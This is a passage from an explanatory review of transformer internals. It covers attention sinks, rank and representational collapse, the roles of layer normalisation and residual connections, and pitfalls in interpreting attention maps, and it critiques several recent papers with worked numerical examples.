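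*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) represents a chain of reasoning as a directed graph in which each step points to the steps that depend on it. Linear probes recovered a step's depth, the distance between two steps and whether they were directly linked, and worked best in the middle layers and in larger models. Pushing the hidden states towards the correct graph fixed some wrong answers and left most right ones unchanged, so the structure has some influence on the output. These experiments don't show how the model builds the graph or moves through it.

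Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SLASH the Sink* that Llama and Qwen models reconstruct a graph in their attention. When a prompt groups edges by source node, some middle-layer heads give much of their attention to the first token and most of the rest to tokens within the same group, which gives the attention map a faint sawtooth shape. But tokens in a group are close together and repeat the same node name, so attention to nearby or matching text would look much the same.

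They then reduced the attention to the first token and shifted it to the other tokens. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at detecting cycles rose from 39.5% to 90.5%, and the method still helped when they did not group the edges. But when they changed only the heads they had identified as following the graph, accuracy fell to 14.3%. The improvement required changing every head in the selected layers, so it is hard to attribute to those heads in particular.

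Some of the gains may also have little to do with graphs. Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV rose from 0.3% to 67.0%. Guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so the model may at first have failed to give valid answers. On shortest paths, its accuracy stayed at 0% after the change, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

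## Collapse and attention sinks in language models

Liu and colleagues moved attention away from the first token because many heads in a language model give it most of their attention, whatever the text is about. An attention sink is a token that attracts attention without carrying much meaning, often the start token that opens every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. To judge this explanation, we need to know how fast attention mixes tokens and which parts of a transformer already slow the mixing.

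### Attention without residual connections

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied transformers without residual connections or MLPs. Let $\mathrm{res}(X)$ be what remains of the token states $X$ after subtracting the single vector that fits them all best. It is zero when all tokens have the same state. For one attention head, they prove that each layer satisfies

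$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X') \rVert \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\, \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^3$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d$ is the length of a query. If the constant in front is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Averaging on the three-node path only halved the difference between the ends at each layer. Because the exponent itself grows as $3^L$ over $L$ layers, Dong and colleagues call the collapse doubly exponential.

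The collapse is this fast because the attention weights depend on the states. Similar tokens give nearly the same weights to the other tokens, so they receive nearly the same average, and the next round of mixing is more complete. But the guarantee requires tokens that are already fairly similar. With a starting remainder of 2 and the same constant, for example, the bound rises to 8.

Dong and colleagues also removed the residual connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the token states quickly collapsed. The MLPs didn't seem to help, but removing the connections gave them inputs unlike any in training, so this result is only weak evidence about what MLPs do in an intact model.

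Residual connections let information skip layers. In a model with six layers and two heads per layer, 12 routes pass through exactly one head and 64 pass through six. Dong and colleagues isolated such routes in a small trained model that had memorised labels for sentences. Routes through one head were over 80% accurate, while long routes were little more accurate than guessing. A deep transformer may therefore mix its tokens less than one would expect from its number of layers.

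### Masks, normalisation and residual connections

The doubly exponential result doesn't cover models with a causal mask. Under the mask, each token averages over a different set of tokens, which is why the difference between the two tokens in the earlier equal-weights example only halved at each layer.

Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, prove that attention alone still collapses under any mask that lets information from some token reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. After $t$ layers, the distance of the states from their average is at most

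$$C\,(1-\epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the smallest attention weight between tokens that the mask connects, and $r$ is the number of steps needed to reach the farthest token. Under a causal mask, the first token reaches every other in one step, so $r$ is 1. With $\epsilon = 1/2$, the formula gives the halving in the two-token example. If tokens can attend only to their immediate neighbours, $r$ is larger and the collapse is slower, as Wu and colleagues confirmed in experiments.

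The effect of layer normalisation is more disputed. Dong and colleagues concluded that it plays no role, because they treated the rescaling as one matrix applied to all tokens. But normalisation divides each token's state by that state's own size, and Wu and colleagues show that this can keep tokens from merging. In a version of their example, two tokens under a causal mask have the states $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, and all attention weights are equal. The second token averages the two states and gets $(-0.25, 0.07)$. A value matrix that adds twice the first coordinate to the second turns this into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, and rescaling to length 1 returns $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first token also keeps its state, so the two never merge. Without the rescaling, the second token's state becomes $(-0.125, 0.03)$ after the next layer and then moves towards $(0, 1)$.

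Normalisation can prevent collapse but doesn't always do so. Wu and colleagues prove that if every value matrix preserves lengths, normalised tokens still collapse for a wide range of inputs. In their simulations, only a fairly small range of starting states led to the patterns in which tokens stay apart.

Cirrincione (2026) proves in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves the rank of the states unchanged. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because rank does not measure how close the states are. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.001)$ are almost identical and still have rank 2. In the two-token example, the rank is 2 at every finite depth with or without rescaling, but the tokens approach each other only without rescaling.

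The same distinction weakens Cirrincione's claim that residual connections generically rule out the collapse that Dong and colleagues described. If two tokens start with states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each layer adds the average of the two states to each token's state, then after three layers the states are $(4.5, 3.5)$ and $(3.5, 4.5)$. Their rank is still 2, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.97. The theorem also allows exceptions on a set of inputs with zero volume. It concerns only inputs below full rank, which together have zero volume, so as stated it allows all of them to be exceptions.

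Collapse also depends on where the model normalises. The original transformer normalises after adding the attention output to the old state (Post-Norm), so every layer rescales the state that the residual connection carries forward. Many language models instead normalise only the input to attention. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) finds, under simplifying assumptions, that causal attention makes tokens more alike at initialisation by an amount that depends on how much attention each layer adds. In 48-layer Post-Norm models that collapsed during training, the gradients in the earlier layers vanished, which would explain why training didn't undo the collapse. Keriven found a similar problem in deep GNNs.

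Researchers do not see complete collapse in standard trained models. Wu and colleagues ran BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. The token states kept full rank at every layer, but their cosine similarity rose with depth. Some of that rise could come from an offset shared by all tokens rather than from mixing.

### Collapse as the text grows longer

Unlike rank collapse, which affects all tokens and grows with depth, representational collapse affects the end of a text and grows with the text's length. Barbero and colleagues define it using texts that end in the same token twice. The states of those two tokens become nearly equal as the text before them gets longer.

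A single layer can produce collapse. Suppose a text has $k$ tokens with state 0 followed by two tokens with state 1, and the layer adds to each token's state the average state of all tokens so far.

| Zeros before the ones | First 1 becomes | Second 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.111 | 1.200 |
| 98 | 1.010 | 1.020 |
| 998 | 1.001 | 1.002 |

In bf16, both numbers in the last row round to 1, so no later layer can distinguish the two tokens. The zeros are still 0, so the states as a whole have not collapsed. Barbero and colleagues prove that sufficiently strong rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the reverse.

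Lee describes this as oversquashing at the last token. Sharper attention would help, but Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention must spread out over long enough texts. If scores can differ by at most 10, for instance, one token's weight can be at most about 22,000 times another's. Among a million tokens, the highest-scoring one may then get no more than 2.2% of the attention.

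### A bound on one token's influence

To explain how sinks reduce mixing, Barbero and colleagues extend the Jacobian bound used for GNNs to models with several heads. The influence of token $i$'s input on token $j$'s state after $L$ layers is at most

$$C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

The sum runs over all routes from $i$ to $j$ that take one step per layer. $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha_{jk}$ is the total attention that token $j$ gives token $k$ across all heads, plus 1 for the residual connection if $j$ and $k$ are the same token. (The printed definition divides this 1 by the number of heads, but the proof doesn't.)

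Suppose a model with two layers and one head processes a start token $s$ followed by tokens $a$ and $b$. Each layer adds to each token's state the attention-weighted average of the states it can attend to. Information from $a$ can reach $b$ in layer 1 and stay there, or stay at $a$ and reach $b$ in layer 2. If every token spreads its attention equally over the tokens it can attend to, the two routes contribute 0.44 and 0.50, for a total influence of $a$ on $b$ of 0.94. If $a$ and $b$ both give 0.9 of their attention to $s$ and divide the rest equally, the total drops to 0.11.

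This works because the sink comes first. Under a causal mask, $s$ can't receive information from $a$, so attention to $s$ doesn't create a new route from $a$ to $b$. A sink in the middle of a text would collect information from the tokens before it and pass it to later ones.

The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed. In a real transformer, changing a token also changes the weights, so the token's influence can exceed the bound. The formula is therefore a guide to how attention patterns affect mixing. Barbero and colleagues use it to predict stronger sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts.

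### A head that does almost nothing

Attention weights add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. It can, however, give nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector is very short. Suppose the start token's value has length 0.1 and every other value has length 10. A head that gives the start token 0.98 of its attention produces an output no longer than 0.3, so the residual connection carries the old state forward almost unchanged. Full attention to another token would produce an output of length 10.

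Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the text they examined, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

### Removing the start token from Gemma

Barbero and colleagues tested whether sinks limit mixing by giving Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changing "the greatest writer" to "the best writer". They measured how much this changed the token states at every layer, with and without the start token. Without the start token, the one-word change affected the other tokens' states much more, and attention was more evenly spread in the heads they plotted.

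This is direct evidence that the start token limits mixing in Gemma as trained, at least on the paragraph tested. It is weaker evidence for why sinks arise, because removing the start token may also disrupt the model in other ways. In a separate experiment, Barbero and colleagues removed the token from a small model that had always been trained with it in first place, and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A fairer comparison would use models trained without sinks, for example by letting attention weights add up to less than 1.

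Another of their small models, trained without a start token, formed a sink at whatever token came first and had nearly the same loss (2.70). The sink therefore depends more on a token's position than on whether it is the start token.

### Sinks in larger models

Barbero and colleagues then counted sinks in three sizes of Llama 3.1, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. They classed a head as a strong sink if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average. The last column is calculated from their figures.

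| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Strong sinks | Other heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

The share of sinks rises with model size, as predicted. But the larger models also have more heads in each layer, and the number of non-sink heads per layer doesn't fall. The same percentages would appear if each layer needed only a limited number of active heads and the rest did little. Comparing these three models therefore can't separate the effect of depth from that of having more heads.

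The experiment on text length was better controlled. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. All the models reached similar losses, but those trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

### Why heads don't just attend to the same token

A token that attends only to itself receives nothing from other tokens, so this pattern also prevents mixing. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) calls this diagonal attention and examines why sinks are more common. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B.

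One difference is that a diagonal head usually still changes the state, because it adds a transformed copy of the token. The head could output zero only if the token's own value were zero, and later tokens could then copy nothing from that token through the same head. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, under conditions they mostly checked in trained models, an optimal head can output zero only by attending to the start token. The proof assumes that the start token's value is zero.

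Sinks also need smaller weights than diagonal attention, so training should favour them, since it usually penalises large weights. In the simplest case, with $T$ tokens after the start token, the penalty on the query and key weights grows as $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and as $T+1$ for diagonal attention. At $T = 99$, the two penalties are in a ratio of 10 to 100. Súkeník and colleagues trained single blocks on a copying task and found the same tendency. In their longer texts, doubling the length raised the penalty by about 6% for a sink and about 92% for diagonal attention. This could also explain why Barbero and colleagues found more sinks after training on longer texts.

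They also tested the assumption that denser attention mixes tokens more, which need not hold in principle. Suppose two tokens have states 1 and 3, and a head adds −0.5 times what each attends to. With diagonal attention, where each token attends only to itself, the states become 0.5 and 1.5. With equal attention they become 0 and 2, which are further apart. In four trained language models, however, replacing the learned attention with uniform attention clearly raised the average similarity between tokens. This supports Barbero and colleagues on the effect of sinks, but the comparison with diagonal attention shows that limiting mixing can't be the only reason for sinks.

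### Concentration without token attention

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, argues more broadly that any network that weights its sources by comparing their content should concentrate on a few sources and develop low-dimensional states, because the comparison ignores some of the information in the states. In nine transformers, the average share of attention on the most favoured token peaked at between 0.57 and 0.78, depending on the model. In Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attention, the corresponding peak was only 0.23 to 0.31.

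Freezing the input-dependent gate in Mamba removed the concentration, and Balasubramanian concludes that the routing mechanism causes it. But the gate helps determine the weights the experiment measured, so freezing it was likely to make them more even. The result doesn't explain why training produces concentrated weights.

In a model with attention over layers, each layer attends to the outputs of earlier layers and to the original token embeddings. The embeddings received 0.26 of the weight, which rose to 0.34 when Balasubramanian suppressed the most recent output. Attention over layers doesn't mix tokens, so a need to limit token mixing can't explain why the embeddings receive this much weight. They resemble an attention sink only loosely, because they are informative.

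The study also compared GATs with GCNs on three graphs of university web pages. The GATs' states were concentrated in fewer directions on all three, so learned attention doesn't necessarily preserve more variety than fixed averaging. The GCN was more accurate on one of the graphs.

### When smoothing helps

If mixing were always harmful, a change that makes tokens more alike should make a model worse. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found the opposite. An ordinary head works with $PX$, the attention-weighted averages of the token states. A Laplacian head works with $X - PX$, the difference between each token and its average. If the learned weights multiply this difference by −1, the residual connection gives

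$$X - (X - PX) = PX$$

so each token moves all the way to its average. Smaller weights move it part of the way.

In a language model with 1.45 billion parameters, making every head Laplacian lowered validation loss from 0.6850 to 0.6790 bits per byte. In an image classifier with 12 heads per layer, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.73% with three Laplacian heads and to 82.32% with 12. Token states in the modified models varied along fewer directions.

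Smoothing suits image classification especially well because all patches of an image share one label. In text, where neighbouring tokens usually need different predictions, the Laplacian heads made states with the same next token easier to separate from the rest. Similarity is not in itself a fault, as Keriven's models of GNNs also showed.

However, the gains may not come from smoothing alone. When every token attends only to itself, $P$ is the identity matrix and a Laplacian head outputs zero. The head therefore doesn't need an attention sink to output zero, whereas an ordinary head usually does. Counting the sinks in Laplacian models would help show whether this contributes to the gains.

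### Reading attention maps that contain a sink

A head can put a large attention weight on the first token without moving much information from it. Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma's apostrophe head by examining both the attention and the value vectors. For the 78% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, they report only attention, so the claim that these heads do little is an inference. An investigator could test it by measuring the length of each head's output, or by removing the head and checking whether the predictions change.

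A head that attends mostly to the first token on average can still matter on particular tokens. The apostrophe head, for example, would look inactive in a text without apostrophes. The attention weight on the first token can also carry information, since a model can use a marked token's share of attention to count the other tokens.

Deleting the first column of an attention map and rescaling the rest can exaggerate a head's effect. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the start token, 0.08 to a noun and 0.02 to a verb. After rescaling, the noun has a weight of 0.8 and looks dominant, although the head may hardly have changed the state. Deleting the start token from the input is worse, because it changes the computation that the investigator wants to explain.

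It is better to record each head's output directly, before the layer sums them. Cirrincione argues that individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum, but in BERT they usually can be if one knows the weights. Its 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, or 768 in total, which is as many as a token state has, so multiplying the summed output by the inverse of the output matrix returns all 12 heads' outputs.

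### Reading the state at a word's position

The state at a word's position also carries information about other words. In the Gemma experiment, changing "greatest" to "best" altered the states of other tokens even with the start token in place. The size of the change in the whole state doesn't measure how much a particular feature at a later word depends on the earlier one.

If a probe at "dramatist" detects praise, for example, that information may come from "greatest", several words earlier. An investigator could replace "greatest" with a neutral word, then restore it and replace "dramatist" instead. If only replacing "greatest" affects the probe's output, the praise feature came from the context. Showing that the model uses this feature at "dramatist" would still require an intervention at that position.
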